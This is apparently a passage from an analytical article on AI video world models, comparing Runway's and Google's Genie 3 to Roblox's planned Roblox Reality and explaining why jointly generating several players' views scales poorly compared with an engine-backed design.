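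Runway's model has the same resolution and frame rate that Google reported for Genie 3 thirteen months earlier. Roblox's first target for Roblox Reality, 2K at 60 frames per second, requires about ten times as many pixels a second, and 4K would require more than 22 times as many. Runway improved other features, such as sound, control over individual characters and session length. The comparison suggests that Roblox's target is difficult, even though repainting a picture is easier than inventing a world. However, higher resolution may have mattered less to Runway's users than the other improvements.

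ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, may soon join them. *TikTok Parent Reportedly Building AI Model to Rival Google's Genie* (Hayden, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that ByteDance is preparing a model for real-time spatial video and hopes it will support its other businesses. TikTok already competes with Roblox for young people's time. Baszucki had compared solitary dreaming to scrolling through short videos in bed, and ByteDance could offer AI-generated worlds in TikTok, which people already use that way.

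### Can two people share a generated world?

In April Roblox wrote that video world models "are not currently multiplayer" because they store the world as video. The claim is important for Roblox's strategy because, if it is wrong, a company without a game engine could offer a shared world too.

In Runway's clip, a player and a director both influence the same world, but they watch one picture from one camera. The model doesn't have to keep separate views consistent, so the clip is not a strong counterexample.

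A video model can learn to keep two players' views in agreement by generating them together. For players A and B, it would estimate

p(A's next frame, B's next frame | earlier frames of both, A's action, B's action)

The network can then use A's picture while drawing B's. Enigma Labs, a start-up, did this in 2025 with Multiverse, a model of a two-player car race in which each driver sees the other's car. Roblox's statement was therefore too broad, because video models can support multiplayer on a small scale, in a game with few things to keep track of.

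The method becomes expensive as more people join. Suppose each player's frame takes 1,000 tokens and every token attends to every other one. One player needs 1 million comparisons per frame. Two players have 2,000 tokens between them and need 4 million. With 500 players, the number is

(500 × 1,000)² = 250 billion

That is 250,000 times as many as for one player. In Roblox's design, each player's video depends on the engine's record instead of on everybody else's video, so 500 players need only about 500 times the work of one. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because attention is only part of the computation and a program could ignore players who are far apart. But that would require a list of where everyone is, which is already a small piece of a game engine.

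A joint model also doesn't resolve Roblox's objection about crowds, since it would have to generate the intentions of every character that no person controls. Roblox is working on that problem in its engine. At the September conference it also presented technology for adding hundreds of computer-controlled characters to a game, to test the game or keep players company.

Players who join late are also difficult for a joint model to handle. It has no server record to send them, so it has to generate their first view from what the others have seen, and by then the crate may no longer be in anyone's stored frames.
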